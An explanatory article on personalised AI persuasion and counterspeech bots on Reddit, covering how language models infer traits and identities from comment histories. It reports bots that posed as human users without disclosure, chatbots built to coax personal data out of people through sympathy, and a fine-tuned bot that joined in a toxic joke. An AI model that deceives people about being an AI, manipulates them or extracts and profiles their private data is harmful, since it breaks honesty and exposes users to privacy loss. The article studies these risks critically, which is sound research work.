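# Personalised AI persuasion: using comment history and community membership, and the privacy and manipulation concerns

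## What is an intervention bot, and what does personalising it mean?

An intervention bot is an automated account or assistant that addresses a person to try to change their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, usually for a stated social good such as calming a hostile exchange or correcting a false belief. Researchers have run such bots on Twitter and on Reddit, a discussion site with volunteer-moderated forums on different topics. Early bots posted prepared sentences, but newer ones use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and can write a new reply for each person, which makes it practical to take that person's past comments into account.

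Much of this work concerns counterspeech, which means replying to hostile or hateful speech to challenge or calm it. Platforms mostly respond to abuse by deleting comments and suspending accounts. Counterspeech leaves the comment up and is meant to influence what its author does next, or what onlookers consider normal. Volunteers who write these replies find the work draining and cannot keep up with the volume, which is why there is interest in automating it.

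Some intervention bots reply to people's comments unprompted, from accounts those people have never dealt with and may take for human. Someone who chooses to consult an assistant, by contrast, opens the conversation, usually knows that a machine is answering, and can close the window. This difference matters for consent and for what people expect to happen to their data. It also limits what we can learn from laboratory results about bots used outside the laboratory, since most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part in a conversation. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried something in between. With the agreement of the moderators of seven Reddit forums, they invited users who had posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot, and about 12% responded.

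### Generic, adapted and personalised replies

Sam, an invented user, posts a hostile comment in a local politics forum, calling another resident an idiot over a plan to close a road. Sam also uses the same account to post in forums for parenting, debt advice and insomnia support. Sam's comment history is everything the account has posted across these forums. Sam's community memberships are the four forums themselves, and would also include any groups where Sam only reads.

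A bot could answer Sam with a generic message, one written without any information about the reader. For example, it could politely ask Sam to keep the discussion civil, which would suit almost any insult in almost any forum. The generic message is the baseline for judging personalisation. Reading Sam's history is only worthwhile if it helps the bot do better than this.

Adaptation fits a message to the conversation or the community. The bot might use the preceding comments, mention the road, and point to the forum's own rule on insults. Anyone who had written the same comment in that thread could receive the same reply. Personalisation fits the message to the individual, using what the bot's operator knows or guesses about them. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. A bot that could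 see the other three forums might address Sam as a tired parent with money worries. It could do so openly, by mentioning the sleepless nights, or without any visible sign, by adopting a gentler tone and choosing an example about children. In the second case, Sam could not tell the personalised reply from a generic one.

Using community data can be either adapting or personalising. A bot that takes into account that the quarrel is in a local politics forum is adapting to the conversation. If it uses Sam's membership of an insomnia forum, it is personalising, because that is a fact about Sam taken from a place where Sam was talking to other people about something else.

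To personalise, a bot needs a profile, which is a description of a person built from their data. A company might keep the profile in a database for years, or a language model might write it as a short paragraph, use it once and discard it. Sam has stated some of the details in Sam's profile, such as having a young child. The rest are inferred attributes, which are traits such as age, health or politics that the person never stated and that someone guesses from the data. A model might guess, perhaps wrongly, at Sam's income or an illness from when Sam posts and what Sam asks about overdrafts.

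### Early bots that did not profile individuals

The first field experiments involved none of this tailoring. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) selected 242 Twitter users who appeared to be white men and had directed an anti-black slur at someone, and set some aside as a control group. The others received the same one-sentence reminder that such language hurts real people, from an account that appeared to belong to a white or a black man and had either almost no followers or about 500. Only the white account with about 500 followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Compared with the control group, daily use fell by 0.26 more over the first week and by 0.11 more over the first month. After two months the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

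Munger varied the speaker but kept the message the same. To decide whom to address, he scored up to 1,000 past tweets per user for offensive language and inspected profiles by hand. Sending a generic message can therefore still involve a lot of research into individuals.

In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) ran a Reddit bot that posed as an ordinary male user and replied to personal attacks in two forums. It assembled its replies from prewritten modules that expressed disapproval, appealed to general norms of respect, or asked for empathy with the target. Among the 454 accounts the bot replied to, personal attacks fell as a share of comments under all three approaches (from 2.3% to 1.7% for disapproval), with no significant difference between them. The share stayed at about 2% among 437 accounts the bot did not reply to. Those accounts came from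 other forums, so something specific to the two chosen forums could explain part of the fall, although a supplementary comparison with forums of similar content supported the result.

Random assignment deals with that problem. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Reddit trial with data from 2019 and 2020. The bots answered insults with a reply chosen at random from 35 that the team had written in advance. The replies could reduce the rate of insults. Expressions of appreciation worked best, and some of the other strategies did poorly. A manual pilot had convinced the team that bots would be unwelcome in forums about mental health, sports, gaming or men's rights, so the team excluded those forums. This is a crude form of adaptation. Bilewicz and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen r/MensRights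 as one of their two forums.

Disclosure means telling a person that the speaker is an AI, that it aims to persuade, or that it has used their data. Munger deliberately avoided it, as did Bilewicz and colleagues. Munger filled his accounts with harmless remarks about strawberries and the news, because he reasoned that a rebuke would carry less weight with a subject who suspected it did not come from a concerned citizen. Only three subjects accused the accounts of being bots. Bilewicz and colleagues bought an account with an existing history and delayed each reply by three to six minutes to keep the conversations natural.

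### The proposal to personalise moderation

In *Personalized Interventions for Online Moderation*, Cresci, Trujillo and Fagni (2022) proposed tailoring interventions to users. They observed that platforms apply each intervention to everyone in the same way; when Twitter sent warnings to discourage toxic tweets, every recipient got identical text. Yet studies of moderation on Twitter and Reddit had found that people react differently to the same measure, and that some became more toxic after it. An average effect near zero can therefore hide the fact that some people improved and others got worse. In Munger's data, for example, the reminder from the black account with few followers increased use of the slur among the 84 subjects who showed a real name or photograph.

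Cresci and colleagues compared current moderation to giving every patient the same cure. They wanted it to work more like medical treatment chosen for a patient's condition, individual characteristics and environment. In their scheme, software would first profile each user's personality and "social vulnerabilities" from data such as account details, posting or browsing history and social ties. A second system, similar to those that recommend films and music, would estimate which intervention would work best on that user, and language software could write the text. Field experiments would then have to establish whether the personalised intervention worked better than a generic one.

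The proposal is a short research programme with no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites doesn't fully support its conclusion. Personalisation can help only if people differ in how they respond, and the cited studies suggest that they do. That doesn't mean anyone can work out from Sam's comments which reply Sam needs. A doctor who matches a drug to a patient relies on diagnostic tests and on trials in similar patients, but Cresci and colleagues describe matching users to interventions as a new task, for which researchers would still have to build datasets and methods.

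They also listed the use of personal data among the unsolved ethical problems and warned that some actors might use the technique "to manipulate, rather than to persuade". The same information serves both purposes. If a moderator learns that Sam is easier to reach after a bad night, a lender or a political campaign could use that information too. Researchers have since tried out parts of the idea. Cima and colleagues gave a language model users' past comments, and a team at the University of Zurich ran bots on Reddit that drew on guesses about the people they answered.

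### How researchers measure persuasion

People's answers drift during a study for reasons unrelated to the message, so experimenters randomly assign participants either to receive the message or to join a control group that doesn't. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who talked with a bot end up at 58 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. The same average effect could result from everyone moving by 8 points, or from one person in five moving by 40 while the rest didn't move.

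*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion this way in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60. That gap is 27% in relative terms and a little over 2 points in absolute terms, but the percentage sounds much larger. Claims about personalisation need the same care. The relevant measure is the targeting gain, which is the extra persuasive effect of giving each person the message chosen for them, compared with giving everyone the best single message.

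Every such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows its uncertainty. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the advantage of the facts-and-evidence instruction at 2.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.84 to 2.75. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect, but it does not establish that there is none, particularly when the interval is wide.

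When an outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone changed sides in a debate, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. If 20% of a control group and 30% of a treated group change sides, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.43, and the odds ratio is about 1.71. The share of people changing sides is 10 percentage points higher in the treated group, which is an increase of 50%, not 71%. The size of the increase also depends on the starting level. The same odds ratio would raise a share of 50% to about 63%, but a share of 2% only to about 3.4%.

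These measures all concern people who received the message. A cheaper method is to show a message to raters and ask how persuasive they think it would be. Cima and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers judge replies to other people's toxic comments. Raters can recognise a reply that is rude or irrelevant. But none of them is Sam, and their ratings are evidence only of perceived persuasiveness, which in message testing generally is an unreliable guide to which of two messages will change more minds.

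A bot that replies to insults is meant to change behaviour, and changing someone's opinion may not do that. Many of the people who talked with Foote and colleagues' chatbots engaged in good faith, and some expressed remorse, but their toxic behaviour over the following month did not differ significantly from that of a control group. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The instruction to supply information was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures. The researchers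 compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two outcomes. They still caution that comparing personalised with generic messages on opinions alone may mislead about what people go on to do.

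## What can a bot learn about a person from comments and communities?

A bot replying to Sam's insult could use that one comment, everything Sam has posted for years, or several layers of data in between. The deeper layers reveal more about Sam. A stranger could always have read Sam's old posts, but it would have taken hours. Language models now do it in minutes or less, for a few dollars at most.

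### The message, the thread and the forum

The message shows that Sam is angry about the road closure and chose to attack a person instead of the plan. Most comments reveal less. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that 88.6% of Reddit comments are no more than five tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Occasionally, though, a single remark reveals a lot. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

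The thread shows what Sam was reacting to. Perhaps the other resident had mocked Sam first, or Sam had made three reasonable points before losing patience. The forum's norms show how other members will take the insult. In some forums "idiot" is ordinary banter, while in others moderators remove it within minutes. A bot needs only this context to adapt its reply.

### The comment history

Sam's comment history would show whether this was Sam's first insult or the fiftieth, which a moderator would want to know. It would also show that Sam has a young child, has had overdrafts, and often posts at three in the morning.

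Staab and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). After a commercial anonymisation tool removed place names and other identifying words, GPT-4 still got the location right in about 55% of cases, down from 86%.

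These results are now three years old, and they describe favourable cases. The researchers chose comments from 381 forums where they expected to find personal details, and counted only attributes about which their human labellers were at least "quite certain". The labellers relied on what users had posted and nobody asked the users to confirm it, so a "right" answer means that the model agreed with a careful human reader.

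Later models do better on at least some attributes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested a profiling system on 300 synthetic users whose true attributes were known. With GPT-5, it inferred occupation correctly in 97.5% of cases, age in 84.8% and income in 78.9%. Because synthetic comments differ from real ones, the team also ran the system with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 attributes per user, 56% of which the researchers classed as sensitive, a category that included health conditions and relationships. Some clues were incidental, such as one user's worry about fitting into a small sports car, which hinted at their height. The method works less well on people who post little.

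A model can guess a person's politics more accurately from their comments across several forums than from their comments in one. Lee and colleagues took up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 American partisans on Reddit, grouped them by forum, and asked GPT-4o whether each person was a Republican or a Democrat. They scored its answers with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect guessing would score 1. The model scored 0.606 using a person's comments from one non-political forum. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses across all of a person's non-political forums, the score rose to 0.799, not far below the 0.829 from political forums. Comments about religion, economics, science and health revealed more than comments about sport, music or fashion. The researchers had picked users whose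 comments were approved of by fellow partisans, so people with mild or mixed views would probably be harder to classify.

A guess about a person may depend on only a few of their posts. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a profiling system that records which posts each guess relies on. The system succeeded in 84.6% of attempts on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories. Removing the posts it had cited reduced its success substantially more than removing the same number at random. If Sam knew which comments mattered, deleting a handful of them could therefore hide a good deal.

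### The list of communities

Sam might write only "thanks, I'll try that" in the insomnia forum. The comment itself reveals almost nothing, but its location suggests that someone in Sam's life sleeps badly. Forum choice can also hint at age, sex or politics, because people who are similar in these ways tend to gather in the same places. Some forum names reveal an attribute more directly. In Staab and colleagues' data, human labellers could work out 51 attributes only from forum names, such as the name of a forum for Houston residents.

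In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025) tried to predict Reddit users' age, sex and party from the forums where they had posted, without using what they wrote there. They drew on more than 850,000 comments in which users had stated one of these attributes. Forums about skincare and building computers were among the most informative about sex, while those for teenagers and Minecraft players were informative about age.

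The researchers' best general method was naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each forum as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that posting in one forum is three times as common among younger users as among older ones, and posting in another is twice as common. If the two groups are equally large, the odds that someone who posts in both is young are 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The multiplication is valid only if the forums are independent within each age group. Many forums share members, which makes the raw predictions overconfident, so the researchers had to correct for this.

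Accuracy was moderate. Given one man and one woman picked at random, the method ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. The figure was 74% for telling older from younger users and 71% for telling Republicans from Democrats, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even estimates of the share of women in a group of users were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

Many of these errors are unavoidable, because a list of forums doesn't show why someone is there. People join political forums to argue with the members, illness forums because a parent is ill, and debt forums because they advise debtors for a living. Sam may be in the insomnia forum to help a toddler sleep. Lee and colleagues allowed for this when they looked for partisans, counting a user who posted in a conservative forum as a Republican only if the user's comments were consistently popular there. An outside observer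 also sees only the forums where Sam has written something, while Reddit can see which ones Sam reads.

An observer with a full list of a person's communities can also link what the person says in one to what they write in another. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) describes a large dataset of Reddit users who had named their personality type in a forum about personality types. Researchers attached that label to everything these users had written elsewhere on Reddit, including in forums about politics.

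### Summaries and inferred attributes

A model might condense Sam's history into a short profile: "Tired parent of a young child, short of money, loses temper late at night." This summary is easy to reuse, but it leaves out dates, sources and doubts. For example, "short of money" may be based on questions Sam asked about overdrafts during one bad month two years ago.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people checked attributes that a model had extracted from users' conversations with an assistant. The paper considers several errors a model can make, including overgeneralising, mistaking a passing task for a lasting trait, and combining several weak clues into a strong claim. A model could make all three errors about Sam. For example, a parent who spends an evening helping a friend compare loans may end up with a profile that describes a person in debt.

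GraphProfiler cited evidence for over 98% of its predictions, which makes them easier to check but doesn't show that they are correct. In Du and colleagues' study of Reddit users, two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferred attributes and judged every one that the system had marked as confident to be correct. But they had no independent facts about the users, so they would have accepted an attribute inferred from a joke or a lie that looked sincere.

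### How an accurate guess can usually be wrong

Suppose that 10% of a forum's users have a gambling problem, and that a model guesses correctly 85% of the time, both for people who have the problem and for people who don't. Out of 1,000 users, 100 have a gambling problem, and the model flags 85 of them. The other 900 don't, but the model wrongly flags 15% of them, which is 135 people. It has flagged 220 people in total, and only 85 of them, about 39%, have a gambling problem. As a formula:

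(0.85 × 0.10) / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) ≈ 0.39

A model that simply answered "no" for everyone would be right 90% of the time, which beats 85%, although it would never find anyone. The rarer the trait, the worse the problem becomes. If 1% of users had a gambling problem, only about 5% of those flagged would have one. If half of them did, the figure would be 85%. This matters because the traits that a bot's operator might most want to know about, such as an addiction or a recent bereavement, are often uncommon. (Staab and colleagues' 85.5% doesn't fit into this sum, because it averages over eight attributes with different numbers of possible answers.)

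Errors also accumulate across a profile. If a reply to Sam relies on four independent guesses, each with an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 52%.

One remedy is to act only on confident guesses. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's least confident guesses about politics were close to chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. In the gambling example, though, the share of people without the problem who are wrongly flagged would have to fall from 15% to about 1% before nine in ten flagged people had it, assuming the model still found 85% of those who do. A stricter threshold would probably miss more people with the problem, and everyone the model was unsure about would get a generic message.

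### Linking an account to a named person

Sam's account doesn't show Sam's full name, and many people write about debt or illness online only because their accounts don't show theirs. Re-identification means working out who is behind such an account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, the agent identified 25% to 52% of users, and 72% to 90% of the names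 it gave were right.

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. An agent could probably name well below 67% of pseudonymous users, though nobody can easily measure the share without exposing people who want to stay anonymous.

The same team tested whether a model could match two halves of one person's Reddit activity, as if they came from separate accounts. Matching was easier when the person had written more. When the system used only opinions about films and was set so that 90% of its matches were right, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In another test, the researchers split each user's comments into earlier and later halves, with a one-year gap between them. The model-based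 method matched about a third of the users with 99% of its matches correct, while an older statistical method that used only the list of forums each person had posted in matched almost nobody. Sam's comments are therefore much more identifying than a list of Sam's communities, which reveals something about what kind of person Sam is but, with this method, rarely singles Sam out.

Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed sensitive things tended to give fewer identifying details, which offers some protection. But the team narrowed ten of the most identifiable users down to fewer than five LinkedIn profiles each, and singled out one from location, occupation, education and gender alone. That person's inferred profile also included a past family trauma. Sam's forum is about one town's politics, so anyone trying to find Sam would already know which town to search.

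### What an assistant remembers and draws out

Sam wrote the forum posts for other people to read, but may tell a private assistant more intimate things, and some assistants keep notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 people who donated their data. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no explicit request to save anything. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failing at major career decisions. For 35% of the participants, ChatGPT had stored something about health, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless asked. Most notes (84%) were directly grounded in what users had said. The percentages are approximate because the researchers classified the notes with a language model,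 which agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on what counted as personal data.

An assistant that uses its notes can also lead people to reveal more. For example, an assistant that remembers Sam's overdraft might begin a suggestion with "since money is tight at the moment". If Sam replies, "Yes, ever since the car broke down", the assistant saves that too. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, found this pattern in conversations between assistants and 300 simulated users over 80 sessions. With memory on, 38% of the assistant's replies mentioned a personal detail from an earlier session. After the opening turn, simulated users revealed a specific personal fact in 18.5% of their messages, compared with 12.1% when memory was off. The assistant's replies were more helpful with memory on.

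Simulated users had to reveal the truth to correct a wrong guess, and a guess they ignored became entrenched. Refusing to discuss a subject also revealed information. Users without health insurance declined to talk about it more often than insured users, and after a refusal the model's guess shifted towards "not covered". Kaneko and colleagues confirmed the basic effect of memory in a pilot with only eight human participants, so it is still uncertain how strongly real users behave this way. They also found that telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes reduced what a model could infer to about the level without memory, while preserving most of the gain in quality.

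In 2023, Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot designed to collect personal information, with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and users instructed to keep their details private. The chatbot inferred the users' location, age and sex with 59.2% accuracy.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at King's College London with 502 people, who learned its real purpose only afterwards. Some talked with an ordinary chatbot. Others talked with one that asked for personal details outright, one that gave useful help before asking, or one that offered sympathy, other people's stories and assurances of confidentiality. More than 90% of the people who talked with these three kinds disclosed personal data. When the researchers asked for such data on a form, in exchange for a more personalised chat,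 24% of people provided any. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

The chatbots that asked outright for personal information and those that helped the user first collected the most. The sympathetic ones collected less, though still significantly more than the ordinary chatbot, and people saw them as less of a privacy risk. They also appear to have received more honest answers. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, of whom 33 had talked with one of the two kinds that collected the most and four with a sympathetic one. King's College London called the sympathetic strategy the most effective in its press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), and said that malicious chatbots could obtain "up to 12.5 times" more information. The trial doesn't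 support that ranking if effectiveness means the amount collected, but the ranking is easier to defend if truthful answers and a lack of suspicion count for more.

These participants had no particular reason to keep quiet, but the 16,000 people in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute did. They played games of deception that gave them an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. In a talk about the work, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets from users. Gausen gave no success rates for the AI or for humans in the same role, so the size of the advantage is unclear, and secrets in a game are less personal than a debt or an illness.

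An intervention bot can easily end up questioning people while trying to calm them. If Sam has just lost their temper, the bot might naturally write, "That sounds frustrating, has something happened?" This also invites Sam to supply facts that no comment history contains.

### Who can read a comment history now?

Until June 2025, anyone could open a Reddit user's profile and see everything the account had posted. Reddit then introduced a setting that lets users hide all their posts and comments from their profile, or only those from communities they choose. The company's announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Curate Your Reddit Profile Content with New Controls*, said that people don't always want everyone to see everything they share. heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile* suggested that Reddit also had a commercial motive, because users with more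 privacy may post more, which would bring in more advertising revenue. Du and colleagues' remark that Reddit users can't hide their history is therefore out of date.

According to TechBriefly's *reddit adds new profile privacy controls* (2025), comments hidden from a Reddit profile remain visible in the communities where people posted them, and users can't choose individual comments to hide. Marketing-Interactive reports that moderators can still see a user's public activity from the previous 28 days in certain circumstances. Older comments may also survive in copies. Staab and colleagues took the comments they used from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data, and a version of it was publicly available when they wrote.

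What a bot can learn about Sam therefore depends on who runs it. If Sam hides everything, a stranger's bot will find the profile empty, though a bot that already monitors the debt forum would still see what Sam writes there. A moderator's bot might see a month of Sam's activity. Reddit has the whole record, including what Sam has hidden, and the company behind Sam's assistant may have notes that Reddit doesn't have.

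## Does knowing the user's history help a bot write better counterspeech?

The fullest test so far suggests that knowing the user's history can help. When Cima and colleagues gave a language model the surrounding thread and ten of the user's past comments, raters judged its replies to be better counterspeech, and more likely to persuade the user, than replies it wrote from the toxic comment alone. But the thread alone may explain much of that gain, and several other attempts at tailoring made the replies worse. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment, and the longer paper of July 2026 adds an analysis of what went wrong.

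### What the model received

Call the messages in a thread *m*₀, *m*₁ and so on, and the toxic one *m*ᵢ. The bot's reply would come next in the thread:

*m̂*ᵢ₊₁ = *G*(*m*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ)

Here *G* is the language model and *C*ᵢ is the context. A generic bot works from *m*ᵢ alone. If Sam calls a neighbour an idiot, *C*ᵢ could include the remark that provoked Sam, Sam's posts in other forums, or both.

The team used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In every prompt, they told the model to act as a Reddit moderator and write a brief, respectful reply. To adapt the reply to the conversation, they could add up to two earlier messages from the thread. To personalise it, they could add ten of the user's past comments from anywhere on Reddit and tell the model to use them to understand the user's style. Alternatively, they could add a summary of the user's writing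 style and interests, which the same model had written from twenty past comments.

The remaining methods were three kinds of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples so that all its later replies change. One used MultiCONAN, a dataset that pairs hateful statements with rebuttals. Another used Reddit conversations in which people had replied to hateful comments. The third used about 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from five forums on US politics, which the team hoped would teach the model how those communities talk.

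This is a mild form of personalisation. The summary prompt included an instruction not to infer age, gender or other personal information. The ten raw comments were a random sample, so Sam's might include six about a toddler and none about roads. The model could still use any personal details in those comments, but the experiment did not test a bot designed to look for Sam's money worries and tailor its replies to them.

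The team combined the ingredients into 36 configurations and used each to generate one reply to each of 128 toxic comments, for 4,608 replies in all. They chose the comments with Google's Perspective, a tool that scores how likely a message is to drive people out of a discussion. They left out users with fewer than 20 comments in the period studied, so the results don't cover people who rarely post.

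### What raters preferred

People could not rate all 36 configurations, so the team first ranked them with automatic measures. They then took the best and worst configurations from each of three groups: those that only adapted the reply, those that only personalised it, and those that did both. They added the unmodified model with no context as a baseline. For each of these seven versions, they picked the 20 replies closest to its average on the automatic measures.

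Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated 14 replies from 1 to 5 on relevance, truthfulness, adequacy (whether the reply was suitable as counterspeech) and whether an AI seemed to have written it. They also gave two ratings for persuasion, one for whether the reply would bring the person it answered back to the conversation in a civil manner and one for whether it would steer the whole conversation back to civility.

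One group of 2,444 raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply. They rated replies from the unmodified model given the thread and the user's history significantly above the baseline on adequacy and on persuading the comment's author. These replies also scored higher on relevance, truthfulness and steering the conversation, but not significantly. In the 2025 paper, raters who used social media "very often" gave them a significant advantage on both persuasion questions. Replies from the version given only the thread did not differ significantly from the baseline.

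A second group of 2,353 raters also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the user. They rated the thread-only version significantly better than the baseline at persuading the author, but the version with the history had no significant advantage over the baseline on either persuasion question. They rated the version with the history markedly more personalised than the baseline, but they were asked whether the reply was personalised "with respect to the post's context", and a reply that drew on the thread would meet that description.

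It is unclear whether the history helped, because the papers compare each version with the baseline and report no direct test of thread plus history against thread alone. Only one version reached significance, but that is weak evidence that the two differ, especially since it was the other version that reached significance when raters saw the context. Raters never saw replies that the unmodified model wrote from the history alone, or any replies based on a summary.

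The experiment also lacked a useful control, in which the model would get ten comments by somebody else. If those comments improved the reply to Sam just as much, the benefit would not come from knowing Sam. Raters may, for example, have preferred longer replies, since those based on thread and history averaged 74 tokens, against 56 for the baseline.

The sample replies don't establish whether knowing a user's history helps. In one that the researchers present as a success, the model had the thread and ten past comments by a user who had called the Christian god a "genocidal lunatic". It acknowledged that the user might have strong feelings about religion and asked for respect and constructive dialogue. It could have written much the same to anyone who had posted that comment. A reply from the thread-only version draws more clearly on its context, because it mentions Saskatchewan, which the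 toxic comment does not.

### Why training on community style backfired

All four fine-tuned versions scored significantly below the baseline on adequacy and persuasion when raters saw no context, and much the same was true when they did. To find out why, Cima and colleagues checked the replies to all 128 comments for signs of moderation. They counted a reply as lacking moderating content if it didn't open with an imperative, appeal to a norm, or give the user some direction. They also counted replies that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, the threshold they had used to pick the toxic comments.

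| Version | No moderating content | Toxic | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, toxic comment only (baseline) | 0% | 0% | 56 |
| Unmodified, with thread | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| Unmodified, with thread and history | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| Fine-tuned on Reddit interventions, with history | 35.9% | 5.5% | 12 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and Reddit interventions, with history | 65.6% | 3.1% | 14 |
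| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and political forums | 80.5% | 13.3% | 19 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and political forums, with thread and history | 90.6% | 8.6% | 17 |

Most of these failures were harmless but useless. The last version in the table, for example, replied to a coarse remark about the election slogans "red tide" and "blue wave" by saying it was probably more about the colour than anything else. Others were much worse. When a user joked about children "we accidentally forgot to murder", the same version joined in, adding that the children would otherwise grow up to vote for Democrats. A toxicity filter would catch the second reply but let through all the harmless, useless ones.

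In the conference paper, Cima and colleagues suggested that the prompt contained too many instructions and pieces of information for the model to combine well. The 2026 analysis rules this out as the main cause. It compared two versions of the model that differed only in fine-tuning, using the same toxic comment, thread and history in the prompt. The unmodified version always produced some moderating content, while the version fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and the political forums produced none in 116 of 128 cases.

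Bots seem to pick up toxic language from training on the political forums rather than from reading an abusive user's comments. About 19% of the comment–reply pairs from the forums were above the toxicity threshold, compared with 5% in MultiCONAN and 1.5% in the Reddit interventions. Training on the forums multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. Models trained on the forums gave toxic replies slightly less often with the user's history in the prompt (7.6%) than without it (9.9%).

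Fine-tuning mostly changed the kind of message the model wrote. MultiCONAN's rebuttals dispute a hateful claim without addressing the person who made it, and after training on them alone, the model left out moderating content in 82.8% of its replies. Training on the political forums made its replies more conversational. They were shorter and more varied, and raters found them less artificial because they resembled what people on Reddit write. But people on Reddit are mostly not trying to calm anyone down. If Sam's bot had been trained on Sam's local politics forum, it might have learned to take sides about the road.

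*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect of fine-tuning on how human the replies seem. The researchers trained classifiers to tell human counterspeech from replies by Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.99 or higher when the model had only followed a prompt, and 0.86 when it had been trained on human replies. The AI replies were also more polite and less specific than the human ones. Readers may therefore recognise a polite, prompted reply as a bot's, and fine-tuning on human replies can hide that but makes the reply worse.

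Cima and colleagues conclude that it is safer to put context in the prompt than to train it into the model. Their results support this for the datasets they used, but training can work better with other data. Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, trained a small model to rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers, and it matched readers' preferences better than much larger general-purpose models did. They used a language model to simulate readers choosing between versions of an explanation. For part of the training, they used only pairs of versions on which two readers had opposite preferences. This separates what suits a particular reader from what is better written, which the counterspeech experiment did not do. However, the readers were simulated in both the training and the main comparison, so the result shows that a model can learn to match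 another model's predictions of what different people like.

### Why the automatic scores favoured the worst replies

The ranking that Cima and colleagues used to choose the seven versions poorly predicted what raters liked. The two unmodified versions with context, which raters liked best, had ranked last in their groups. Another version had ranked first in its group even though 90.6% of its replies lacked moderating content.

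Seven versions can be paired in 21 ways. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. For the automatic ranking and the raters who saw context, it was −0.43:

(6 − 15) / 21 ≈ −0.43

The two rankings therefore agreed on only 6 of the 21 pairs. For the raters who saw no context, tau was −0.05, about what unrelated rankings would give. The two groups of raters agreed on 17 pairs. With only seven versions, chance alone would produce a tau at least as far from zero as −0.43 about a quarter of the time. We can safely conclude that the automatic scores were no help in choosing a reply, but not that a low score is a good sign.

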